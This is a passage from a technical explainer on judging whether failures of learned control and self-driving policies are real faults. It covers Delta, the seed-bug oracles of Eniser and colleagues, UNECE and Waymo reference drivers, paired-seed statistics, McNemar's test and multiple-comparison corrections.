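4. It reports a bug if the challenger's total exceeds the tested agent's total by more than a chosen margin δ.
5. It stores the new state for later use if the tested agent's run was unusually novel, if the challenger earned more, or if the two runs had unusually little in common.

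The score in step 1 is αD + βG + λ(1 − I), where α, β and λ are weights. D measures how novel the tested agent's run was, and I is the share of the regions it visited that the challenger also visited. G is e^(challenger's reward − tested agent's reward), so it grows very quickly when the challenger does better.

He and colleagues tried Delta on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper). The table shows results for their most productive type of challenger, which mostly chooses actions found in the recordings.

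| Task | Tested agent's average reward | Challenger's average reward | Starting states flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 |

Delta flagged the most starting states in Acrobot, the one task where the challenger did slightly worse on average. This is possible because Delta searches for states where the challenger wins (a in the earlier table of paired runs) and never reports those where it loses (b). The flags therefore don't show which agent is better overall. He and colleagues say the challenger needs to win only from particular starts.

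Each flag still proves a shortfall, because Delta assumes that neither the agents nor the environment behave randomly. But the shortfall may be tiny. In the experiments by He and colleagues, δ was always zero, and an Acrobot agent loses one point per step, so reaching the target one step later is enough for a flag. Many flags can also reflect the same weakness. When the team grouped the tested agent's runs by similarity, the thousands of flagged starts in MountainCar fell into three or four patterns of behaviour.

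A stronger challenger doesn't necessarily flag more states. When trained with another method, the challenger earned a higher average reward in CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot but flagged fewer states in all five tasks. Delta found 50.2% more bugs on average than competing methods, which used the same challenger, so the improvement came from a better search for starting states rather than a better challenger.

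A challenger's failure to win does not confirm that the tested agent is nearly optimal, although He and colleagues argue that it does. The challenger learns only from the tested agent's runs, so if those runs never include a good way through a difficult situation, it is unlikely to find one. He and colleagues acknowledge that Delta can miss shortcomings in regions that the first phase explored poorly.

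### A challenger in a noisy environment

He and colleagues also extended Delta to random environments and tested it on a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind. They ran both agents five times from each starting state and applied a *Mann-Whitney test*, which compares every reward in one group with every reward in the other. They reported a bug if the challenger's rewards were significantly higher at the 5% level.

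Five runs per agent give 25 pairs. If the agents are equally good, all 252 ways of dividing the ten ranked rewards between them are equally likely. The challenger wins at least 21 pairs in 12 of these (4.8%), so the threshold in the exact version of the test is 21 wins.

Delta flagged an average of 88 states, compared with 1,739 in Hopper without wind. The number fell partly because each state needed five times as many runs within the same two hours, and probably also because the rule was stricter.

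This version of Delta is closer to the definition of a fault because it compares the agents over several draws rather than one. It has two weaknesses:

- A 4.8% false alarm rate applies to every state tested. If the agents were equally good from 1,000 states, the test would still flag about 48 of them. He and colleagues don't describe any correction for this.
- Five runs can miss rare failures. A challenger that falls over on 10% of draws has a 59% chance of not falling in any of its five runs, and the test may then prefer it to a slightly slower agent that never falls.

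### A standard set in advance

Every comparison so far leaves the tester some freedom to look for an alternative policy after the failure. A regulator can remove much of this freedom by specifying the comparison policy beforehand. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) does so in *UN Regulation No. 157* for cars that keep to their lane automatically. The regulation entered into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record.

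The regulation covers three dangerous situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, and the car ahead brakes hard. A crash counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would have avoided it. The regulation describes two such drivers. The first can only brake. When a car cuts in, it reacts as follows.

1. It notices the other car once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
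2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and another 0.75 seconds passes before it brakes.
3. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose this driver is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h cuts in. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before braking starts, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 metres before the speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres when the other car becomes noticeable. With a gap of 8 metres the crash is unpreventable, and with 11 metres the automated car has to avoid it.

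The second driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, at up to 4 metres per second squared when the risk is moderate and up to 6 when it is critical. The two drivers may disagree about a given situation, and the regulation allows guidance from either, so the tester must choose one before seeing the results to keep the standard fixed.

A fixed standard can still be wrong about how well people drive. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both simulated drivers on 38 real incidents in which a car cut in and the human driver narrowly avoided a crash. One of the simulated drivers generally braked later than the humans had, and it crashed in three of the incidents. Those crashes were clearly preventable, because the humans had avoided a crash in all 38 incidents. For the same reason, the study could not find cases where the model would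 have avoided a crash that a human didn't.

### Waymo's reference driver

The self-driving car company Waymo uses a more detailed standard called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that reaction times depend on how a situation unfolds, so a fixed delay can be misleading. NIEON takes its reaction times from a model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes. After the reaction time, it brakes or steers. Its braking increases at a constant rate up to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). NIEON never looks away from the danger, which no human driver manages all the time.

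Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, reconstructed fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's system in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The system had to take urgent action in 16 of the simulations. It avoided 12 of these crashes, and NIEON avoided 10. The researchers report that the system had a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON in every case. If so, NIEON never avoided a crash that the system didn't, which means that both avoided the same 10 crashes, only the system avoided another 2, and neither avoided the remaining 4.

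NIEON takes over only once the conflict has begun, starting from the speed and position Waymo's system had at that moment. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to isolate the emergency response. Like a short rewind, the comparison therefore can't show whether the system got into the conflict by driving too fast.

In its routine testing, Waymo also gives NIEON some hindsight. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. A human would have to choose without knowing the outcome. Partly for this reason, Waymo compares its system with NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across from the side, rather than requiring it to match NIEON in every scenario. Within each group, Waymo's system must have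 no more collisions and no more serious injuries than NIEON.

That rule compares a with b within each group, which is fairer than relying on single scenarios. But the totals don't estimate crash rates on real roads, because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The tests also ignore later collisions with other road users, such as when the car swerves into the next lane and someone else hits it. Waymo makes NIEON stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists by shortening its reaction time.

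In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates how a driver's beliefs change as a situation develops, and it chooses its own evasive manoeuvre, which could remove the advantage of picking the best of three outcomes afterwards. Unlike NIEON, it can also model a driver who slows down before a conflict begins. These are the company's own claims, but other researchers can examine the public code for the research behind the model, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025).

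### What a fixed standard can't show

A fixed standard does not make a single seed conclusive. If a regulator made "always right" the standard driver in the earlier two-lane road example, every crash of "always left" would look preventable, even though "always right" is the worse driver.

Meeting the standard doesn't show that a policy is free of faults either, because the best possible policy may fail far less often than a human driver. UNECE expects automated cars to be able to prevent some crashes that its regulation classes as unpreventable. A car that has only those crashes meets the standard, although a better policy might have avoided them all.

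### Matching the comparison to the purpose

A permissive comparison is a good starting point for debugging. If a complete search finds no surviving sequence, the engineer can set that run aside. Otherwise, trying other settings of the same policy is more useful than trying an unrelated one, because it suggests a repair. Hindsight does limited harm at this stage, since a false alarm mainly wastes the engineer's time. The engineer can also use the relaxations of Eniser and colleagues, which need no second policy because they compare a policy with itself on an easier state.

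A tester deciding whether to replace one version of a policy with another should compare the new version with the old one, however poor the old one is. The tester should choose the seeds before running either version and count the failures of both. If only the new version fails on 12 of 1,000 seeds and only the old version fails on 30, the new version's failure rate is 1.8 percentage points lower. The 12 new failures are still worth examining, but they don't mean that the update made the policy worse.

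Assigning responsibility requires a standard that was set before the failure and uses only the information available to the driver at the time. The comparison should begin early enough to include the conduct in dispute. If the complaint is that a car approached a crossing too fast, a reference driver who takes over at that speed can't show whether it did. Someone also has to decide whether to hold the car to the standard of an ordinary driver, a driver who never looks away, or the best automated system available, because simulated runs can't settle the question.

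## How often do failures flagged this way turn out to be real faults?

A seed-bug shows that some policy would have survived the same seed, but a state is faulty only if some policy would fail less often from it over all seeds. Only measurement can show how often seed-bugs come from faulty states. Eniser and colleagues made the main measurement by looking for seed-bugs in three small games and comparing them with estimated failure probabilities.

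### Comparing a policy with itself

Their method runs the tested policy π from two starting states, s and t, where t is a relaxation of s, such as the same road with one car removed. In symbols, every policy σ has a counterpart τ such that, on every seed r,

F(τ, t, r) ≤ F(σ, s, r).

If π survives from s but crashes from t on the same seed, the crash is a seed-bug, as we see by taking σ to be π. If we instead take σ to be the best policy from s and average over all seeds, we get P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s). So π has a fault at t if it fails more often from t than from s.

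The basic oracle uses the result for single seeds.

1. Run π from the test state t on seed r. If it survives, report nothing.
2. Make one small random change that turns t into a harder state s, for instance by adding a car at a safe distance.
3. Run π from s on seed r. If it survives, report the failure from t as a seed-bug.
4. Otherwise try another harder state, up to 500 in total.

The changes have to be small because a policy that fails from t will probably fail from a much harder state too. The 500 attempts also give the oracle some hindsight, because it in effect tries 500 imaginary cars on a known seed and needs only one that would have led the policy to safety.

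An extended version of the oracle also uses the runs that π survives. It makes up to 500 easier versions of the test state and reports every one from which π fails on the same seed. A slower oracle tests for faults directly by estimating π's failure probability from the test state and from up to 500 harder states. It uses 50 runs for each state and reports a fault if π fails less often from any of the harder states.

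### The games and the policies

| Game | Source of randomness | Policy's average reward | Easier state | Harder state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Cars enter and leave the road | 21 (best possible about 30) | One car ahead removed | One car added |
| LunarLander | Starting velocity, force of the engines | 175 (best possible 200) | Lower ground | Higher ground |
| BipedalWalker | Shape of the ground, starting forces in the joints | 302 (300 for finishing, plus small extras) | Smoother ground | Rougher ground |

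Eniser and colleagues trained the Highway policy for 20,000 runs and the other two for a million each. Their fuzzer produced test states by taking up to three random steps at a time in Highway and up to 25 in the other games. Each test lasted 24 hours, and the seed-bug oracles tried one seed per test state.

### The results

Enişer's thesis reports the same experiment with somewhat different figures. It used 30 runs per failure probability instead of 50, and a lander policy with an average reward of 205 instead of 175.

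| Average result | 2022 paper | 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Highway: seed-bugs found by the basic oracle | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Highway: seed-bugs found by an exact check | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Highway: faults reported by the slower oracle | 553.2 | 631.6 |
| Highway: faults found by an exact check | 588.7 | 650.1 |
| LunarLander: seed-bugs confirmed as faults | 98% | 99% |

The exact check for seed-bugs followed every possible run from the test state on the chosen seed. In the 2022 figures, the basic oracle found 89% as many seed-bugs as that check, so it missed few avoidable failures. Eniser and colleagues also tried a simpler test, based on the rule that a policy shouldn't change its action when the problem gets easier. This test reports a seed-bug if π survives a harder state but takes a different first action in the test state. After the team removed false alarms, it had found only 40.3 seed-bugs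 in Highway. It can't detect failures where π starts with the same action and goes wrong later.

In LunarLander, the basic oracle reported an average of 59.1 seed-bugs, which are cases where the policy π failed from an easier state but survived from a harder one with the same seed. In 98% of these cases, π's estimated failure probability was also higher from the easier state, which confirmed a fault.

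Without the relaxation check, the false alarm rate would have been much higher, because at least half of the lander's failures were unavoidable. Enişer reports that a search program had up to 15 minutes per state to examine every possible run. He attributes the high share of unavoidable failures to the fuzzer, whose random actions easily put the lander in states from which it could not be saved. The figure therefore describes these test states and is weak evidence about ordinary landings.

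For Highway, the team reports only that most seed-bugs were faults. The evidence is a graph in which the number of confirmed seed-bugs is close to the number reported, but the vertical scale is logarithmic, so even a gap of 10 or 20% would look small. The team could have used the exact checks to calculate what share of seed-bugs came from faulty states, but neither the paper nor the thesis gives that figure.

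In BipedalWalker, the oracle found an average of 13.3 seed-bugs. All of them are faults by definition, since nothing random happens after the run starts.

The extended oracle found far more seed-bugs, about 16,000 in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander according to the thesis. Neither publication reports checking these against failure rates, so the 98% figure doesn't apply to them.

### Faults that the oracle missed

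A seed-bug in these games was good evidence of a fault, but not finding one did little to show that the policy was sound. Even if every state the basic oracle reported in Highway was faulty, the oracle missed 88% of the faults there, mostly because the policy did not fail on the one seed it was tested on.

Faulty states were also very common in Highway. Enişer's fuzzer took an average of 73 seconds to add a state, or roughly 1,180 states in 24 hours. With 650.1 faults among them, about 55% of the test states were faulty, partly because the definition counts any excess over the lowest possible failure probability, however small. A tester who flagged test states at random would be right more than half the time, so high agreement in Highway is weaker evidence of the oracle's accuracy than it seems. The same oracle could have a lower success rate with a better policy, because fewer of the states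 would be faulty.

The basic oracle is faster, but in Highway this saved little time overall. Enişer measured 0.4 seconds per state for the basic oracle and 10.1 seconds for the one that compares failure rates. Since each state took 73 seconds to produce, the slower oracle would have lengthened the whole test by about 13% and reported more than eight times as many faulty states. The basic oracle's speed matters more when test states are quick to produce. Without the requirement that new states differ from old ones, the fuzzer took only about a millisecond for each.

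Checking only the reported seed-bugs against failure rates is also fast. In Highway, the basic oracle and this check together took an average of 0.6 seconds per state. The check removes false alarms but can't recover faults that the basic oracle missed.

### How reliable the confirmation is

The team counted a fault as confirmed if π failed more often in 50 runs from the easier state than in 50 runs from the harder one. They used no significance test and left statistical confidence bounds to future work. If π fails in half of all runs from each state, the easier state will still show more failures about 46% of the time by chance, so a single confirmation of this kind is weak evidence.

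The overall figure of 98% is more reliable. If π fails no more often from the easier state than from the harder one, a comparison on fresh seeds will wrongly confirm a fault at most half the time, so at least half of such cases should remain unconfirmed. Only 2% of the seed-bugs were unconfirmed, so such cases probably made up no more than about 4% of the total. Some of the unconfirmed seed-bugs may also have been faults, because π can fail equally often from both states and still do worse than the best policy.

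The slower oracle has a bigger statistical problem because it makes up to 500 comparisons for each test state. Suppose the best possible policy and π each fail on 10% of draws from the test state, and π also fails on 10% of draws from each of 500 harder states. There is about a 0.5% chance that 50 runs from a given harder state contain no failures, but about a 92% chance that this happens for at least one of the 500. The oracle would then almost certainly report a fault that doesn't exist.

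In practice, harder states often have higher failure rates, which makes such errors less likely. But some of the 553.2 reported faults in Highway may still be false alarms. Eniser and colleagues state that every fault this oracle reports is also on the exact list, but their proof requires exact failure probabilities rather than estimates. The two totals are close, at 553.2 and 588.7, but this doesn't show that the two lists contain the same states.

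The LunarLander figure also depends on lower ground being easier. Enişer argues that in all three games, the decisions that avoid a crash from the harder state also avoid one from the easier state. This is convincing for Highway, where the other cars never react to the agent, but less convincing for the lander. If a lander touches down gently and then switches off its engines, the same commands above lower ground would switch them off while it was still in the air, and it would hit the surface harder. A good policy can probably manage the longer descent, but it has to fire the engines more often, and their force is random. The oracle and the confirmation both rely on lower ground being easier, so the 98% is not evidence that it is.

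### Choices that help on some draws and hurt on others

None of the three games was built around the kind of choice that makes a sound policy produce seed-bugs. The two-lane road is built around such a choice. A truck blocks the left lane on 10% of draws and the right lane on 30%, and the driver can't see it in time. If a broken-down car also stands in plain view in the left lane, the driver makes the best available choice by going right, and crashes on 30% of draws. If the tester removes the broken-down car, the best choice is to go left, so the driver does that and crashes on only 10%.

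Whenever the truck is in the left lane, the driver survives the harder state by going right and crashes in the easier state by going left. The oracle therefore reports every crash in the easier state as a seed-bug, although the policy has no fault there. In a game made up of such junctions, all the reports could be false alarms.

Comparing failure rates would correct this mistake, because the driver crashes less often from the easier state. With 50 runs from each state, the two rates would come out in the wrong order by chance less than 1% of the time.

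Highway may contain some choices like this, because cars enter the road at random. In LunarLander, random variation in engine force probably rarely turns a bad manoeuvre into a good one, which may explain why nearly all of its seed-bugs were confirmed.

### When removing a car changes the traffic

The proof for single seeds also requires the random events to stay the same when the tester changes the starting state. If Highway draws one random number per car at each step, removing a car shifts the later numbers, as adding one did in the earlier example. π's survival in the heavier traffic would then no longer show that any policy could have survived the lighter traffic on the same seed.

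The paper doesn't explain how Highway assigns random numbers to cars, but Eniser and colleagues have published their software, so a tester can check. A simple test is to remove a car that never comes near the agent, repeat the agent's actions and see whether the remaining traffic changes.

A comparison of failure rates still works when the numbers shift, because it needs only P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s).

### Later measurements

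A search found only one later measurement of how often seed-bugs are faults, in Enişer's thesis. It uses the same games and method, so it is not independent confirmation.

*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* extends the relaxation method by designing such oracles automatically, whereas Eniser and colleagues chose their harder and easier states by hand. But it can't show how often a seed-bug is a false alarm, because it covers classical planning, where every seed-bug is a fault.

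## How many further seeds does it take to confirm a fault?

The share of seed-bugs that are faults depends on the game and the policy, so a tester has to check each suspicious failure directly. The tester returns the tested policy A and the comparison policy B to the same starting state, runs both on new seeds, and counts the discordant seeds. If A alone fails on a larger share of all seeds than B alone does (a > b), A has a fault. But the tester sees only a sample of seeds, and chance can produce a gap in that sample even when the two policies are equally good.

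### Why the flagged seed doesn't count

The tester has to leave the flagged seed out of the count, because A's failure on that seed is the reason for the check. Suppose A alone fails on 10% of seeds and B alone on another 10%, so neither is better. If the tester adds the flagged seed to 19 fresh ones, A's measured failure rate will be, on average, 5 percentage points higher than B's, when the true difference is zero.

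Counting the flagged seed also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the policies are equally good, each new discordant seed is as likely to go against A as against B, so four of them will all go against A one time in 16. Counting the flagged seed as a fifth lowers the apparent probability to 1 in 32, but that seed was certain to go against A because it was flagged for doing so.

Fresh seeds also give B a fair test if the tester chose it because it survived the flagged seed. But if the tester runs several comparison policies on the fresh seeds and keeps the best, that policy's results on those seeds will be biased in its favor, and the tester needs another set of seeds to check it.

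The tester should also fix the number of seeds in advance. Someone who keeps adding seeds until the gap looks convincing will eventually succeed, even if the two policies are equally good.

Finally, each new seed has to redraw everything the driver couldn't know. If the saved starting state includes the hidden truck's position, every rerun will repeat it, and running more seeds will only make the tester more confident of a fault that doesn't exist.

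### The precision of a paired comparison

On each seed, let D = F(A, s, r) − F(B, s, r). D is 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails, and 0 if both policies do the same. Its average over all seeds is a − b, the gap in failure probability. D² is 1 on every discordant seed and 0 on all others, so it averages a + b, and the variance of D is

Var(D) = a + b − (a − b)².

The gap measured on n seeds has a *standard error* of √(Var(D)/n). With enough seeds, the measured gap lies within two standard errors of the true gap about 95% of the time.

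Suppose the tester compares policy A, "always right", which fails on 30% of draws, with policy B, "always left", which fails on 10%. The variance of the difference between their results depends on the coupling, which is how the simulator links one policy's chance events to the other's.

| Simulator | Only A fails | Only B fails | Var(D) | Seeds for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
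| One truck, so the lanes are never blocked together | 30% | 10% | 0.36 | 144 |
| Separate number for each lane | 27% | 7% | 0.30 | 120 |
| One shared number, so a blocked left lane means a blocked right lane | 20% | 0% | 0.16 | 64 |

The true gap is 20 points in every row. With a standard error of 0.05 (5 points), the estimate usually falls between 10 and 30 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many seeds.

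The tester could also give A and B different seeds, which makes their runs independent in any of these simulators and requires 120 seeds per policy. Sharing seeds therefore requires 56 fewer seeds per policy in the shared-number simulator but 24 more in the one-truck simulator.

These numbers are for a large gap between failure rates. Eniser and colleagues confirmed faults with 50 independent runs from each of two starting states. With that many runs, the standard error of the difference in failure rates can be as high as 10 percentage points, so the test can easily miss a small fault.

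### When shared seeds help and when they hurt

Another way to write the variance shows when common random numbers reduce the noise:

Var(D) = Var(F for A) + Var(F for B) − 2 × covariance.

When each run either passes or fails, the covariance is c − P(A, s) × P(B, s), where c is the share of seeds on which both policies fail. The product P(A, s) × P(B, s) is the share on which independent runs would both fail. Sharing seeds therefore helps if the policies fail together more often than independent runs would, and hurts if they do so less often. In the two-lane example, independent runs would both fail on 3% of seeds. With one truck, the policies never fail together, and with one shared number, they fail together on 10% of seeds.

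Using common random numbers doesn't guarantee any benefit. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, point out that a single shared random number can produce virtually any relation between two systems, including a harmful one. They look for conditions that guarantee a benefit, the most important being *monotonicity*. If raising any of the random numbers moves both systems' results in the same direction, the covariance between the results can't be negative.

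Suppose a higher number always makes the car ahead brake harder, and harder braking never turns a crash into a safe run for either policy. Then A and B will tend to crash on the same seeds. The single truck case does not meet this condition, because the draws that block one lane leave the other clear.

Glasserman and Yao give an example in which two types of customer share one server. If customers of one type arrive sooner, they delay the others. Using common random numbers may then be less precise than using separate ones for comparing one type's departure times in one system with the other type's in a second system.

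*On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with a typical inventory model in which sharing random numbers across policies produced a negative correlation between the policies' results and made the estimate of their difference noisier. Giving each source of randomness its own stream and using the same streams for every policy usually, but not always, reduced the noise most.

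The method used to turn random numbers into events also matters. *Inversion* arranges the possible outcomes in order and uses exactly one random number per event to pick a point along the list, so a higher number never gives a lower outcome. For a single event in each system, this gives the largest possible covariance if both results rise with the outcome. *Acceptance-rejection* instead draws candidates until one passes a test, which can take any number of draws and so misalign the rest of the run.

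Glasserman and Yao prove their guarantees for queue-like simulations that meet two further conditions. An event must not cancel another already under way, and changing the order of events must not change which events can come next. Driving policies can easily violate the second condition, since passing a junction before a lorry arrives leads to a different situation from passing it afterwards. Glasserman and Yao offer the conditions as guidelines for systems that don't meet them exactly, and advise checking what happens when events change order.

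Sharing seeds usually helps most when the two policies are nearly the same. Suppose an old and a new version of a policy each fail on about 10% of seeds, but their results differ on only 1%. The variance of D is about 0.01 with shared seeds and 0.18 with separate ones, so sharing cuts the number of seeds needed by a factor of about 18. If the simulator misaligns its random numbers, most of this benefit disappears.

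### Shared seeds in a simulated economy

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* shows how large the benefit can be when results are scored numerically. In its simulated economy, 100 households and a government learn by trial and error. The government sets taxes, and in one version it can also pay everyone a basic income. Both versions were trained on the same 22 seeds, under three objectives for the government. Across seeds, the correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for output per person and wealth inequality.

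The table shows the estimated effect of allowing a basic income when the government aimed for both high output and low inequality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone has the same amount.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval with pairing | 95% interval without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
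| Tax as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

The paired comparison clearly showed a fall in wealth inequality. Without pairing, the interval included zero and was 4.6 times as wide, so reaching the same precision with separate seeds would have taken about 20 times as many runs. Pairing helped less when the government aimed only for high output. The correlation for wealth inequality was 0.68 in that case, and even the paired interval included zero.

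These seeds also control training, so each seed produces two newly trained governments. The study therefore compares two training regimes rather than two fixed policies. It can show that allowing a basic income tends to produce governments with lower inequality, but not whether a particular trained government has a fault.

The high correlations may not carry over to fixed policies either. The study suggests that each seed steers learning towards one of a few broad types of tax policy, and that adding a basic income then changes the policy only slightly. Two fixed driving policies have finished learning, so any correlation between their results would need another cause, such as heavy traffic that makes both crash.

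### McNemar's test

The standard error shows how precise the measured gap is. For a test of whether the gap could be due to chance, statisticians use a method from McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*. If A and B have the same failure probability, then a = b, and each discordant seed is equally likely to go against either policy, like a coin toss. The test therefore asks how surprising the split would be for a fair coin. If A alone fails on x seeds and B alone on y, it computes

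z = (x − y) / √(x + y).

Suppose that on 100 fresh seeds, only "always right" fails on 30 and only "always left" fails on 10. Then z = 20/√40 = 3.16. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 0.16% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. The tester can conclude that "always right" has a fault. Its measured failure rate is 20 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 32.

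For a gap of this size in the one-truck simulator, the tester would need about 75 seeds to have an 80% chance of a significant result. In the shared-number simulator, 100 seeds would typically give a split of 20 to 0, for which z is 4.47. The policies fail as often as they do in the one-truck simulator, but the evidence is stronger because "always left" never fails on a seed where the other policy succeeds.

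The test ignores seeds on which both policies survive or both fail. If the remaining seeds split 30 to 10, the p-value is the same whether the tester ran 100 seeds or 10,000, although the gap in failure rates is 20 points with 100 seeds and only 0.2 points with 10,000. Patterson and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for the difference, because it also shows whether the difference is big enough to matter.

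The formula for z is an approximation, and the choice of version matters when there are few discordant seeds. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions. In one example, a medical study with 7 discordant pairs in one direction and 1 in the other, the approximate test gives a p-value of 3.4%. The exact test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities, gives 7.0%. The *mid-p* test, a compromise that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value, gives 3.9%.

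Fagerland and colleagues then calculated each version's false positive rate in 9,595 situations with no real difference. At a 5% threshold, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it is stricter than intended and misses more real differences. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the situations, but was never higher than 5.4%. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, and the test detected real differences almost as well as the approximate test, so it is a good default for a tester with few discordant seeds.

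### When failures are rare

On the emptier stretch of road from the first example, the policy crashes on 3% of draws and the best possible driver on 1%. The tester would need 1,560 separate seeds per policy to bring the standard error down to a quarter of the gap, as in the two-lane table. If the policy also crashes on every seed where the best driver does, shared seeds reduce this to 784. If the two never crash on the same seed, shared seeds increase it to 1,584. The increase is small because two rare failures would seldom coincide anyway.

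Even when B never fails alone, the exact test gives a p-value below 5% only if A alone fails on at least six seeds. If A alone fails on one seed in 1,000, the tester has to run 6,000 seeds on average to find six such failures.

A cheaper option is to check only whether A's failure probability is below some limit. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, describe a tool that does this for any program with random behaviour. The tester writes an ordinary pass-or-fail check and chooses two numbers: the highest acceptable probability p of failing the check, and an error probability ε. The tool finds the smallest number of runs k for which

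(1 − p)ᵏ + pᵏ < ε.

The first term is the chance that no run fails when the failure probability is exactly p. The second is the chance that every run fails, which is negligible when p is small. The second term appears because the method comes from the *coupon collector's problem*, the problem of finding how many draws it takes to see every possible outcome at least once. With ε = 5%, a limit of 1% requires 299 runs and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The tool stops and reports a violation as soon as one run fails.

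Christensen and colleagues tried this on learned policies for two games. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it and often slides sideways. In Cliff Walking, it must avoid falling off an edge. They estimated each policy's true failure rate from 100,000 runs, then applied the tool 100 times. The limit was 1% for falling into a hole and 0.1% for the other requirements.

| Requirement | Training runs | True failure rate | How often the tool reported a violation |
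|---|---|---|---|
| Small lake: avoid the holes | 30 | 1.6% | 100% |
| Small lake: avoid the holes | 40 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Large lake: avoid the holes | 15,000 | 1.2% | 99% |
| Large lake: avoid the holes | 20,000 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Small lake: finish within 100 steps | 100 | 0.2% | 99% |
| Large lake: finish within 200 steps | 25,000 | 6.0% | 100% |
| Cliff: stay on for 30 steps | 25,000 | 0.7% | 100% |

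The tool reliably detected policies above the limit. But a single failure doesn't show that a policy is above the limit, although Christensen and colleagues claim it does. A policy that fails on 0.5% of draws is within a 1% limit, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. None of the policies with a 1% limit had a measured failure rate between zero and the limit, so these experiments don't reveal the problem.

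A violation isn't necessarily a fault either. Even the best possible driver on the emptier road crashes on 1% of draws, so it would fail the 299-run test 95% of the time. The test can't show whether another policy would do better, because it involves running only one.

A pass is more informative. If A passes on all of 299 fresh seeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of draws. Any fault in that state must then be smaller than 1 percentage point, even if the best policy never fails there. The flagged failure may still be a fault, but the tester can decide whether one that small is worth pursuing.

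A tester who knows which chance event causes the failures can also save runs by making that event more common. Suppose a truck blocks the left lane on 0.1% of draws. The tester could have the simulator place it there on 10% of runs and count each of those runs as 0.01 of a run (0.1% divided by 10%). The other runs would each count as 1.11 (99.9% divided by 90%). The weighted failure rates are still correct on average, and the tester sees a hundred times as many blocked lanes. This method, called *importance sampling*, can make the estimate worse if the tester makes the wrong events more common.

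### Testing many states at once

A 5% threshold produces more false alarms the more states a tester checks, as with Delta's test in windy Hopper. Suppose A is worse than B in 50 of 1,000 states and equally good in the rest. A test with an 80% chance of detecting each difference would find 40 real faults, but chance could add about 24 false ones, so more than a third of the reports would be wrong.

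The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which Patterson and colleagues recommend for comparing several learning algorithms. The tester divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 1,000 states, each state's p-value must be below 0.005%. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, even if the tester uses the same seeds in every state.

If every discordant seed goes against A, the correction raises the number of discordant seeds the exact test needs from 6 for a single state to only 16 at the stricter threshold. But a split of 30 to 10, with an exact p-value of 0.22%, would no longer be enough if the tester had checked more than 22 states.

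Testing in two stages further reduces the number of seeds needed to confirm a fault. The tester first runs a quick test on all 1,000 states, then tests the 50 most suspicious on fresh seeds. The second stage has only 50 comparisons, so 11 discordant seeds against A are enough if none go against B. This works only if the tester excludes the first-stage seeds from the second count.

The same problem arises when a study measures many outcomes. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* reports twelve paired intervals, one for each of four outcomes under each of three objectives. In the table above, the interval for wealth inequality would still exclude zero after a correction for twelve comparisons, but the interval for income inequality, which only just excludes zero without one, would not.

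A tester may also want to compare A with several policies on the same seeds. Standard procedures can compare many systems with one control, or each system with the best of the rest. *Using Common Random Numbers and Control Variates in Multiple-Comparison Procedures* adapts these procedures to common random numbers. When a difference exists, its intervals are more likely than the standard ones to both contain the true difference and exclude zero.

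### When the agent itself is random

If the agent makes random choices that the environment seed doesn't control, the tester has to decide whether to run more seeds or to repeat the runs on each one. Suppose the tester uses n seeds and runs each policy m times on every seed, with independent random choices by the agents. The variance of the measured gap is

(V + W/m) / n.

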